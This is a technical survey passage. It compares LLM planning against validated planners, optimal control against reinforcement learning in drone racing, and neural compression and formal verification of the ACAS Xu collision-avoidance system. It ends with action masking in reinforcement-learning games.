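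Code written by language models does not always run. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) covers problems where a planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones. With heuristics from Claude Opus 4.6, the planner solved 148 of 180 problems, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced no working heuristic in five of the six domains.

### What a checker cannot supply

VAL rejects every invalid plan, so a system that uses a language model's plans only after VAL approves them is as safe as one that uses LAMA's, relative to the same problem description. But VAL cannot repair a plan or find another, and GPT-5 produced no valid plan for 155 of the 360 tasks with ordinary names. Such failures are harmless only if the system can safely do nothing, as when a warehouse planning tomorrow's deliveries can try again but not when a train is approaching a blocked junction.

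Asking the model again helps only if each attempt has a reasonable chance of success. If each independent attempt has a 30 per cent chance, ten attempts all fail about 3 per cent of the time. If the chance is one in a thousand, even a thousand attempts all fail about 37 per cent of the time. If the task has no solution, every attempt fails, and the user cannot tell from the failures alone whether another attempt might succeed.

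Models could declare a task unsolvable, but older ones rarely did so when it was. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, tested four models without built-in reasoning, including GPT-4o. The models recognised an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 attempts (9 per cent), and wrongly declared a solvable task unsolvable once in 1,440 attempts. In a previous study, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, had recognised 27 per cent of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks. Current models may do much better, but size alone may not be enough. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were better at judging whether an action was allowed, but hardly any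 better at judging whether a state could be reached.

A checker can confirm that a task has a solution by following a single plan, but to confirm that no solution exists, it needs evidence that rules out every possible plan. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) presents a proven-correct checker for such evidence in problems where actions take time. A solver or a model must first produce the evidence, though, and on large tasks that can be harder than finding a plan. LAMA can prove that no plan exists only if it finishes its search. It found no plan within its limits for 156 of the 360 tasks, but running out of time does not show that a task is unsolvable.

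For solvable tasks, a validator makes it safe to run a planner and a language model side by side and accept whichever plan passes. LAMA and GPT-5 were good at different domains, so together they solved at least 257 of the 360 tasks with ordinary names, while LAMA alone solved 204 and GPT-5 alone solved 205.

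## Racing drones by optimal control and by reinforcement learning

Racing drones have to fly through a series of gates in a fixed order as fast as possible without hitting anything. The drones here are quadrotors, which steer by varying the thrust of four propellers. The controller has a hundredth of a second to choose each command, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 20 centimetres. The planner LAMA, by contrast, had half an hour for each task, and the blocks did not move while it searched.

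*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero et al., 2023) compares reinforcement learning with optimal control in drone racing. Optimal control computes commands by minimising a cost function under a mathematical model of the drone.

### Planning a lap and correcting it in flight

The model is a set of equations that predict the drone's position, orientation, velocity and rotation a moment later from their current values and the thrust of each rotor. A planner uses these equations to find the fastest way to fly through all the gates without exceeding the rotors' maximum thrust. Planning takes hours, so it has to be done before the race.

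A real drone soon drifts off such a plan, and a second program has to correct it in flight. The usual method is model predictive control (MPC). At every step it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise the sum over k = 0, …, N of ‖x_k − x_ref,k‖²_Q + ‖u_k − u_ref,k‖²_R

subject to x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) and the thrust limits

Here x_k is the drone's predicted state k steps ahead, u_k is the command at that step, f is the model, and "ref" marks the values in the plan. The weights Q and R set the penalty for each kind of deviation. The drone carries out only the first command, measures its new state and solves the problem again. *MPCC++* (Krinner, Romero and colleagues, 2024) describes a later controller that looks 20 steps, or 0.8 seconds, ahead and repeats the calculation 100 times a second, so it has 10 milliseconds each time to choose 80 rotor thrusts.

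Model predictive control (MPC) uses a numerical solver rather than a symbolic one. Thrust can take any value within its range, so the solver does not try values one by one and backtrack. It starts from a guess, usually its previous answer, replaces the problem with a simpler one that is accurate near that guess, and moves to that problem's solution. The result may be better only than nearby solutions, and the solver does not prove that nothing better exists. MPC still belongs in this comparison because it computes commands from an explicit model with stated limits and needs no training, though somebody has to tune its weights.

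Song and colleagues also tested contouring control, a form of MPC that follows a path without set times for reaching each point. *Model Predictive Contouring Control for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Flight* (2021) introduced it for racing. The controller maximises progress along the path, with a penalty for straying from it. The drone need not be able to fly the path exactly, so a program can generate the path quickly by treating the drone as a moving point.

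### A reward for approaching the next gate

The RL policy of Song and colleagues does not follow a path. Its input is 36 numbers: three for the drone's velocity, nine for its orientation, and 24 for the corner positions of the next two gates. A network with two layers of 256 units turns these into a total thrust and three rotation speeds, which a faster low-level controller converts into motor commands.

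The reward at each step is

r_k = d_{k−1} − d_k − 0.01 ‖ω_k‖

where d_k is the distance to the centre of the next gate and ω_k is the drone's rotation speed. If the drone gets 0.4 metres closer while turning at 5 radians a second, it earns 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35. A crash costs 10 points, and finishing earns 10. Lap time would be a more direct reward, but it arrives only at the end of a lap.

Apart from the small penalty for turning, the rewards between two gates add up to the distance covered, however long the flight takes. A faster drone still gets a higher return, because later rewards are discounted and because it passes more gates before the episode ends.

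The researchers trained the policy with PPO in hundreds of simulated copies of the track at once. An untrained policy crashes early in a flight, so starting every flight at the first gate would have given it little training on the later ones. Instead, the researchers started the drones hovering at points all around the track. Once the policy could pass gates reliably, they started new flights from states it had reached in earlier successful flights. Training took ten minutes on an ordinary workstation.

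### Lap times and crashes

The main test used a track with seven gates, two of them stacked vertically. The drone flies through the upper gate and immediately dives back through the lower one. All three methods used the same simple model of the drone. The two optimal-control methods used it for planning and control, and RL used it for training. Song and colleagues tested the methods in a simple simulator, in a simulator with realistic aerodynamics, and on a real drone. The simulated tests started from 50 random positions and included a delay of 40 milliseconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 80 centimetres. The table gives average lap times and the percentage of successful flights.

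| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | no lap, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | no lap, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was the fastest method when it worked, but a time-optimal plan leaves no thrust in reserve. Suppose the plan has the drone accelerate from rest at 30 metres per second squared for one second, covering 15 metres. If the real rotors deliver 10% less acceleration, the drone covers only 13.5 metres, and because it is already at full thrust, it can't make up the missing 1.5 metres. When the plan calls for the next turn, a controller that tries to rejoin the planned path may cut the corner and hit a gate. On the real drone, trajectory tracking crashed straight after launch.

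Optimal control can fly this track reliably at lower speeds. Earlier researchers had flown it in 6.12 seconds without a crash by planning with less thrust than the drone could deliver, and in 5.8 seconds with a cautiously tuned contouring controller. In practice, RL was therefore roughly half to three quarters of a second faster per lap.

Song and colleagues also trained a policy for a more powerful drone, whose maximum thrust is about twelve times its weight. The drone reached 108 kilometres an hour and an acceleration of 12.58 g, and completed all 15 of its test laps on the same track.

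### Whether RL had the better objective

Song and colleagues conclude that RL won because "it optimizes a better objective", not because it is a better optimiser. To test this, they first trained an RL policy to minimise the same cost as MPC, the deviation from the planned trajectory. The policy followed the trajectory less accurately than MPC in both simulators. Both methods matched the optimal lap time of 4.9 seconds in the simple simulator and failed in the realistic one. These results are good evidence against the idea that RL simply optimises better.

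They then trained policies with the same RL algorithm on both objectives, without varying the simulated physics during training. The policy trained to track the trajectory failed in the realistic simulator, but changing the objective to rewarding progress was enough for the policy to pass every gate.

The researchers did not test the remaining combination, MPC with the gate-progress objective, because they consider that objective unsuitable for classic optimal-control methods. Their experiments therefore show that following a time-optimal trajectory is a poor objective for a real drone, but they do not show that only RL can use a better one.

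Krinner and colleagues gave MPC more freedom in another way, by surrounding the path with a tunnel that is wide between gates and narrows to fit through each one. Leaving the centre line carries only a small penalty, so the controller can choose a route within the tunnel and cut close to the corners of the gates. They tested it on the same track and type of drone, and compared it with the published RL results.

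| Controller on the real drone | Lap time | Successful flights |
|---|---|---|
| Contouring control, automatically tuned | 5.67 s | 59% |
| With the tunnel | 5.41 s | 100% |
| With the tunnel and a corrected model | 5.38 s | 100% |
| RL | 5.35 s | 85% |

MPC thus came within 0.03 seconds of RL without crashing. Its safety advantage over RL is less certain because each test had only ten flights. Ten flights without a failure are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

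These results help to separate three possible causes of optimal control's earlier failure: the split between planner and controller, errors in the model, and the short time for each decision. The tunnel controller still follows a path drawn in advance, so the split alone did not cause the failure. The penalty for leaving the line did, together with the difficulty of tuning it. The older contouring controller had 18 parameters to tune on this track, and the tunnel version had eight.

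Model errors mattered mainly when the objective left no margin for them. The tunnel controller flew without crashing using the simple model. Adding a correction for air resistance and other effects, fitted to real flight data, saved about 0.1 seconds per lap in simulation but only 0.03 seconds on the real drone. The RL policy rewarded for progress also coped with realistic aerodynamics after training only on the simple model.

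The effect of the time limit is harder to isolate. It did not stop MPC from following a given trajectory better than RL, but it is the reason MPC is given a trajectory planned in advance. If a solver could recompute the fastest complete lap every 10 milliseconds, the drone would never have to rejoin an outdated plan. Pausing a simulated drone while the solver worked would test this directly, but Song and colleagues did not try it.

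The time limit also weakened the guarantee. Krinner and colleagues prove that a controller with hard tunnel walls can always find another command that keeps the drone inside, provided that the model is correct. But their real-time solver makes only one round of improvement per decision and can't always satisfy hard walls, so they replaced the walls with a penalty of ln(1 + e^(−100h)), where h is the distance inside the wall. If h is in metres, the penalty is 0.007 at 5 centimetres inside the wall, 0.7 at the wall and 5 at 5 centimetres outside it. This discourages hitting a gate but doesn't forbid it, much like the collision penalty in RL, so the proof doesn't guarantee the perfect record seen in tests.

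Tuning may also explain some of the original gap. In the realistic simulator, contouring control succeeded in 20 per cent of Song and colleagues' flights but in all of Krinner and colleagues'. Krinner and colleagues had tuned it automatically over 600 simulated flights, though the test conditions also differed. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) warns that such unequal treatment can produce misleading comparisons. It found that when both sides were carefully prepared, a classical controller (geometric, not MPC) was more accurate in slow flight and RL was better in agile manoeuvres.

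### Cheap data from a simulator

RL needed a lot of experience here, but it was easy to collect in simulation. Song and colleagues do not give the number of training steps. In *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023) used about two million samples for the simpler task of hovering on the spot, which is about eleven hours of flying at 50 decisions a second. On a real drone, every early crash would also have required repairs.

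RL still needed a model, in the form of a simulator. The ten minutes of training used the same equations as the optimal-control methods, and the researchers also had to measure the real drone's properties and delay. But RL made fewer demands on the model. MPC needs equations that a solver can work with in milliseconds, while RL only needs to run the model forwards, so the model can easily include delays, crashes and random variation. Krinner and colleagues also say that their controller took considerably more engineering effort than RL, partly because they had to compensate for delays and deal with solver failures.

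Researchers prepare a policy for differences between simulator and reality by varying the simulated physics during training, a method called domain randomisation. Song and colleagues varied air resistance and the thrust that each command produces. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), which describes a racing drone from Delft University of Technology, went further and varied most of the model's parameters by 40 or 50 per cent for most of its networks. Guido de Croon, a member of the team, says in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that training took "millions of tries" in a stripped-down simulator without camera images. The control network receives only an estimate of the drone's position and motion, which a separate program computes from the camera and motion sensors.

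The simulator predicted MonoRace's real completion times well but not its crash rates, because it did not model errors in the drone's state estimates. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem for an earlier drone, Swift, by measuring such errors in real flights and adding similar ones to the simulation.

Most racing policies are also specific to one track. According to the *Drone Racing* page of the Robotics and Perception Group, the Zurich laboratory behind several of these studies, they fail on unfamiliar layouts and need complete retraining. One of the group's newer methods trains a single policy on many tracks, while a second policy designs tracks that are difficult but manageable. Retraining for ten minutes is a short delay before a race on a known track, but a drone that meets new obstacles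 on every flight can't stop to retrain.

### A predictive controller inside the policy

Romero and colleagues combined the two methods by making MPC the last stage of the policy. A network takes the same observations as before, but instead of commands it outputs the weights of a cost function, which it keeps updating during flight. MPC then uses the model to find the commands that minimise this cost within the thrust limits.

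Training the network with PPO requires calculating how a small change in a weight would change the command. The researchers therefore used a differentiable version of MPC, which can calculate this from the solution of its optimisation problem. The reward is again progress towards the next gate. MPC could not handle this objective directly, but RL turns it into a series of costs that MPC can handle, which supplies much of what was missing from the earlier experiments. The controller looks only two steps ahead, and the network learns to account for the longer term.

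On the track with the stacked gates, the combined controller was no faster than plain RL on the real drone, averaging 5.40 seconds per lap compared with 5.39, and it succeeded in 87.5 per cent of flights compared with 85.7. The combined controller did better in simulations of conditions absent from training. In two of these, the drones started up to three times as far from the usual position as in training. In another, a gust with a force of one and a half times the drone's weight hit it as it flew a vertical course. The table gives the percentage of successful flights.

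| Simulated test | Plain RL | MPC tracking a trajectory | RL with MPC inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal course, unfamiliar starts | 75 | 65 | 90 |
| Vertical course, unfamiliar starts | 54 | 72 | 64 |
| Vertical course with a gust | 6.5 | 0 | 83 |

MPC alone was the most reliable on the vertical course without wind, but it flew at less than half the speed of the others. The combined controller also performed better than plain RL when the researchers changed the drone's mass or inertia without retraining.

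Training took eleven and a half hours instead of 21 minutes, because every update required solving many optimisation problems. A decision took 13.5 milliseconds instead of 0.5, within the 20 milliseconds available. Looking five steps ahead would have taken 37.5 milliseconds, which exceeds that limit. In *CA-AC-MPC*, Buo, Cammarota and colleagues (2026) moved the calculations to a graphics processor and greatly reduced both times without losing performance, though they tested this only in simulation.

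Putting MPC inside the policy does not guarantee a safe flight. The differentiable version guarantees that commands respect the modelled limits of the rotors, but it can't enforce limits on the drone's position, such as staying inside a tunnel.

### Races against human pilots

In June 2022, Song and colleagues' policy recorded faster laps than three professional pilots, two of them international champions, who had practised on the track for a week. But 36 cameras around the arena gave the policy almost perfect information about the drone's position, and it reacted with less delay than the pilots.

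The Abu Dhabi championship of April 2025 removed the first of these advantages by allowing each autonomous drone only one camera and its own motion sensors. MonoRace won the knockout tournament against human pilots. Its control network has three layers of 64 units and sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. It flew two laps of eleven gates in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 seconds in the semi-final, and neither opponent recorded a time. Neither side recorded a time in the final, though Bahnam and colleagues count it as a win for MonoRace. Two human pilots who raced for the lower places took 19.14 and 19.71 seconds.

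The faster networks were less reliable, so the team trained several and kept slower ones for safer flights. The most reliable took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 88 per cent of its 43 flights. The network that won the separate time trial completed five of seven flights and crashed in the other two because violent manoeuvres overloaded the accelerometer. To fix this, the team replaced the accelerometer's readings with predictions from an explicit model of the drone whenever the two differed too much. All three flights with this correction succeeded.

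*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another entry, which used separate planning and control modules. Its top speed in the time trial was 43 kilometres an hour, while MonoRace reached 102 on the competition track. The two teams also estimated their drones' positions differently, so the gap can't be attributed to the control method alone.

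A human pilot, MinChan Kim of South Korea, won the next championship, in January 2026. The organisers' statement, ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), reports that TII Racing set the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.03 seconds, but that its drone narrowly lost the best-of-nine final to Kim. The Khaleej Times reported that the score was 4–4 when the drone hit a gate in the last race and could not recover. Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team, said the difference between them was that Kim, who had also crashed during the contest, had managed to fly on. She added that unfamiliar lighting can confuse the drone's camera, and that turbulence from another drone can disturb its sensors until it loses control.

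## Aircraft collision avoidance solved in advance and compressed into a network

Optimal control plans a racing drone's lap before the race, but only for one route. If a problem is small enough, a program can instead work out the best action for every possible situation beforehand. The aircraft then carries these actions in a table and doesn't search or learn in flight.

Engineers designed the ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems this way. When another aircraft, called the intruder, comes too close, the system advises the pilot or the drone how to manoeuvre. *ACAS X*, a page by the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, lists versions for airliners (Xa), large drones (Xu), small drones (sXu) and helicopters (Xr). *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that such systems are hard to build because sensors are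 noisy and pilots respond in different ways.

### Working backwards from the collision

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the part of ACAS Xu that gives turn advice to drones. The system models an encounter as a Markov decision process with seven state variables: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. The five actions are a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees a second, a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees a second, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

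Dynamic programming solves such a model backwards in time. The score of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The program already knows the scores one second later, so each step needs only multiplication and addition.

A toy version has two states, "on a collision course" and "clear". Suppose the penalty is 100 points for a near-collision and 1 point for each second of turning. The aircraft stay on a collision course with probability 0.6 if the drone flies straight, because the intruder may turn away, and with probability 0.2 if the drone turns. Once clear, they stay clear.

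With one second left, flying straight scores 0.6 × (−100) = −60 and turning scores −1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −21. Turning is better, so being on a collision course at that moment is worth −21. With two seconds left, the program repeats the calculation with −21 in place of −100, and so on.

| Seconds left | Fly straight | Turn | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −60.0 | −21.0 | Turn |
| 2 | −12.6 | −5.2 | Turn |
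| 3 | −3.1 | −2.0 | Turn |
| 4 | −1.2 | −1.4 | Fly straight |

At four seconds, waiting is better because the intruder may turn away, and the drone still has time to turn if it doesn't. The time to start turning follows from the penalties and probabilities rather than from a rule someone wrote.

This method needs no training data, though people have to estimate the probabilities. It finds the best policy for the model, but that policy may still allow collisions. Near-collisions carry a large penalty, as in RL, but are not forbidden. In the toy version, an encounter that begins four seconds out ends in a near-collision with probability 0.6 × 0.2³, or about 1 in 200.

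### A table too large for the aircraft

The ACAS Xu table stores five scores for each of 120 million states on a grid. These 600 million numbers take up more than 2 gigabytes, even after engineers made the table 180 times smaller by dropping states in regions where the scores vary smoothly. In flight, the computer looks up the grid point nearest to the measured state. To allow for sensor noise, it does this for several likely states and weights the scores. If there are several intruders, it looks up each one separately and combines the scores, which avoids an even larger table.

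Two gigabytes is not much for a modern computer, but the designers wanted to use existing aircraft equipment because certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. They considered anything under 120 megabytes small enough for that equipment.

Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the table. This is imitation learning from a solved model, which provides the right answer for every state on the grid. They first tried decision trees, which sort states by a series of yes-or-no questions. Trees of up to 100 megabytes still gave a different action from the one in the table in more than 6 per cent of states. A network with six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 megabytes and differed in 2.02 per cent. Training took four days on a machine with four GPUs.

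When trained with the usual objective, minimising the average squared error in the scores, the network reproduced only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advice. The best two actions often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can swap them. The researchers then added a penalty for scoring the best action too low or any other action too high, which raised the figure to between 90 and 94 per cent.

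The network was also 50 times slower than looking up the table, which was a serious problem because the system may have to handle 30 intruders within one second. The team replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five possible previous advisories. Only one network runs for any given state, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

Julian and colleagues then simulated 10 million aircraft encounters with noisy sensors. A reversal is a switch between a left turn and a right turn.

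| System | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 2.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.85 | 4.8% |
| 45 networks, one penalty handled separately | 1.56 | 4.4% |
| 45 networks, final version | 1.45 | 3.1% |

The first version of the network had a quarter more near-collisions than the table. One cause was a penalty for ending an alert while the aircraft were still due to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty creates a sudden jump in the scores, which networks represent poorly. The team removed it from the training data and added it back to the network's output with an ordinary formula. They also trained the final version to account for adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight.

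With every simulated encounter weighted equally, the table had 1,472 near-collisions and the final networks had 1,451, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The networks were about as safe as the table on average, and they took up about a fiftieth of the space the designers considered acceptable.

### What the compression lost

The table gives the same advice for every state that rounds to the same grid point, so a program can check it one entry at a time. A network can change its advice anywhere between two grid points, so matching the table at both does not prove that it matches in between. Even on the grid, a disagreement rate of 2.02 per cent amounts to about 2.4 million states. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that the networks came without a proof that they prevent collisions from every starting position.

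*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used a constraint solver, also called Reluplex, to check an early prototype of the 45 networks. The solver looks for a counterexample. Its variables are the network's inputs, internal values and outputs. The constraints describe the network's arithmetic, the range of inputs to check and a violation of the desired property. If no solution exists, the property holds for every input in that range, including those between grid points.

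Nearly all of the network's arithmetic is linear, and solvers handle linear constraints quickly. The exception is the ReLU, a unit that outputs max(0, z). A solver can treat it as two linear cases: "on", where z is positive and the output is z, and "off", where z is negative and the output is 0.

For example, a network might add two such units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1. To prove that the output never reaches 1.5, the solver checks four cases. If only the first unit is on, the output is x, and if only the second is on, it is −x. Both are at most 1. The units can be both on or both off only at x = 0, where the output is 0. The output is therefore below 1.5 in every case.

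Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, each either on or off, which gives 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most never need checking. In the small example, if x lies between 0.2 and 1, the first unit must be on and the second off, so neither needs splitting. Reluplex keeps tightening such bounds, and after it had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off. It also delays splitting by letting a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, and it splits the unit only after repairing them five times.

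These savings are not guaranteed, because checking such properties is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues proved this by showing how to turn any 3-SAT formula into a network. But in a test on eight simple problems with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved each one within 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

### Properties that held and properties that failed

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on dozens of networks and others on just one. The table shows seven of them, with the two about an intruder straight ahead combined.

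| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores within a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Similar encounter: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring action | Proved for 1 network, failed for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
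| Near intruder from the left: strong right turn | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | Failed | 11 hours |

Reluplex proved the remaining three properties, the slowest in 50 hours.

Thirty-five of the failures were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may advise continuing a turn even when the intruder is far away. The other failure was a real error, because the network's advice for that input was inconsistent with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of this error, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

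A solver that needs hours to answer one question is too slow to advise an aircraft every second, but engineers can use it on the ground to check the network that gives the advice before installing that network. The check covers infinitely many inputs, which no number of simulated encounters can do. However, Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors but acknowledged that this did not fully guarantee correct results.

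### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Checks that took days in 2017 now take at most a couple of minutes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that included the same ten properties, in 186 combinations of property and network. Three programs settled all 186, including those on which Reluplex had timed out, with a limit of 116 seconds each. They found that 139 held and 47 failed. Some of the improvement comes from hardware, since the programs ran on GPUs or 64 processor cores. The leading programs also use better methods, which calculate bounds for many units at once and split only where those bounds are too loose.

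Larger networks are still difficult, but size is not the only obstacle. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 129 of 200 questions about image classifiers with about 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and just 125 of 200 about vision transformers with fewer than 80,000. Its own team had proposed both sets of questions and left out many of the easy ones.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. One test consisted of 50 questions with hidden counterexamples, so none of the properties held. The winner found all 50, but NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 false proofs, and another program, CORA, reported 18. Kaulen and colleagues hope that future contests will require proofs that a separate program can check.

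For ACAS Xu, the table gives the right answers to check the network against. A policy trained by RL has no such reference, so *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) compares a policy's actions in different situations. For example, a program that controls internet traffic should not send faster when more data is getting lost. A solver can look for two situations that differ only in the amount of loss, where the policy sends faster in the one with more loss. This method revealed unexpected errors in policies for video streaming, wireless networks and internet traffic.

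### From one answer to a whole encounter

Each of Katz and colleagues' ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advice and on how the aircraft move between one piece and the next. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked entire encounters. They assumed that sensors are perfect, that advice is followed immediately and that the intruder flies straight at constant speed.

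Bak and Tran's program starts from every state in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. It calculates which states could have led there one second earlier, given the networks' advice, and repeats this step. If it gets back to a state in which the aircraft are more than ten nautical miles apart, where encounters begin, it has found a path to a collision. To make this manageable, they round each state to a grid before the network receives it, which in effect turns the network back into a table.

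Refining the grid revealed encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, also led to a collision. Tighter limits on the drone's own speed made it possible to prove the rounded system safe. The collisions show that a network can pass many checks of individual answers and still fail to keep aircraft apart. They don't show that compression caused the problem, since the table also allowed some near-collisions in Julian and colleagues' noisier simulations.

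In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), other researchers proved that two complete but simplified public systems are safe. One, VerticalCAS, advises pilots to climb or descend, and a version of it is now a standard test for programs that check whole encounters.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for a test in which an aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is descending. The difference in height must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. This is stricter than avoiding a collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting. CORA settled each version of the test in under a quarter of a second.

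When the aircraft started out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved the encounter safe if the pilot always responded with the middle permitted acceleration, but found a violation for the same network if the pilot chose the worst one. An aircraft descending at speed v that levels off with acceleration a loses v²/2a of height. The middle response to advice to stop descending is 9.4 feet per second squared, so the aircraft loses 27 feet and keeps a separation of at least 102 feet. The weakest permitted response is 14 per cent lower, at 8.05, so the aircraft loses 31 feet and the separation can fall to 98.

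## A card game and a grid puzzle with rules added to the learner

In the aircraft case, solvers checked a network after training. Constraints can also guide a policy while it learns and acts. Spieker tested this on two small games. For each game, Spieker used PPO to train one agent without constraints and three agents with a constraint model inserted at different points.

### Three places to insert a rule

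An observation mask hides or disguises the parts of the network's observation that could lead to a forbidden action and leaves the rest unchanged. In a game with an inventory, for example, it could leave out items that are currently dangerous to use. The mask doesn't restrict which actions the network can take, so a forbidden action remains possible.

In action replacement, the program checks the action the network has chosen. If the action breaks a rule, the program substitutes a fixed default, an action chosen by a simple heuristic, or the nearest permitted action. This works with any agent because it requires no changes to the agent itself. However, the agent may learn incorrectly because, after a replacement, its reward is for an action it did not choose.

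An action mask works inside the agent, before the agent chooses an action. The program multiplies the probability of each forbidden action by 0 and that of each permitted action by 1, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A multiplier between 0 and 1 can discourage an action without forbidding it.

### The mask for one hand of cards

The first game is a one-player version of The Game, a card game by Steffen Benndorf. The player tries to place 98 cards, numbered 2 to 99, on four piles. Two piles rise from 1 and two fall from 100, so each card must be higher than the top of a rising pile or lower than the top of a falling one. The only exception is a backward jump of exactly ten, such as playing 32 on a rising pile that shows 42. The player holds eight cards and draws two more after playing two. The game ends when the player has no valid move.

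The network receives twelve numbers, four for the tops of the piles and eight for the cards in the hand. Each action places one card on one pile, which gives 8 × 4 = 32 actions. Suppose the rising piles show 60 and 75 and the falling piles show 48 and 30. The table gives the mask for a sample hand, with 1 for a valid move.

| Card | Rising pile at 60 | Rising pile at 75 | Falling pile at 48 | Falling pile at 30 |
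|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 38 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 53 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 58 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 65 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 71 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the 32 moves are valid, including three backward jumps (50 on 60, 58 on 48 and 65 on 75). An untrained network that gives every action the same probability would choose an invalid move 69 per cent of the time. With the mask, it would choose each valid move with probability 1/10.

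The observation mask helps much less with this hand. It hides only the 53, which can't be played anywhere, by showing its slot as empty. That covers four of the 22 invalid moves, and the network has to learn to avoid the other 18.

Action replacement takes effect only if the network picks an invalid move, such as 71 on 75. The program then makes the valid move with the smallest difference between card and pile, here 65 on 60. This wastes the 65, which could have set the other rising pile back by ten.

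Each agent trained for 50 million frames, playing 64 games in parallel. Spieker repeated every training run ten times. The agent gained 0.1 points for each valid move and lost 0.1 for each invalid one. At the end of the game, it received one point for every card it had placed.

The agent with the action mask did best from the start and soon reached a high level. Action replacement came second and the observation mask third, and both beat the agent without constraints. The observation mask's score swung widely near the end of training. Spieker explains that a card rarely fits on none of the piles. Far more often it fits on some but not others, and hiding the card cannot convey that. The observation mask hides no cards until both falling piles have dropped below both rising ones.

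### Why masks speed up learning

Masking saves the time an agent would spend on invalid moves, and it also keeps training from suppressing actions that are valid in other states. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how this suppression happens without a mask. A network uses the same parameters in every state, so when an action fails in the states an agent visits, training makes it less probable both there and in states the agent has not reached yet, where it may be valid and necessary.

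The effect was large in Craftax, a game of crafting and dungeon exploration with 43 actions. An untrained network standing on a staircase uses it with a probability of about 2.3 per cent. Without masks, this probability fell below 0.01 per cent within 50 million frames and stayed below 1 per cent for more than 100 million. With masks, it stayed at roughly 50 per cent or more. In one comparison, an agent needed 84 per cent of its training frames to reach a return of 1.0 without masks and 63 per cent with them. The backward jumps in the card game are also seldom valid but very useful, so their probability may fall in the same way.

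An agent trained with masks also comes to depend on them. When the researchers removed the masks after training, the average return in Craftax fell from 45.6 to −0.9, while an agent trained without masks scored 43.9. Training the network to predict which actions are valid solved most of this problem, and an agent using its own predicted masks scored 43.2. The labels for that training came from the game's exact rules.

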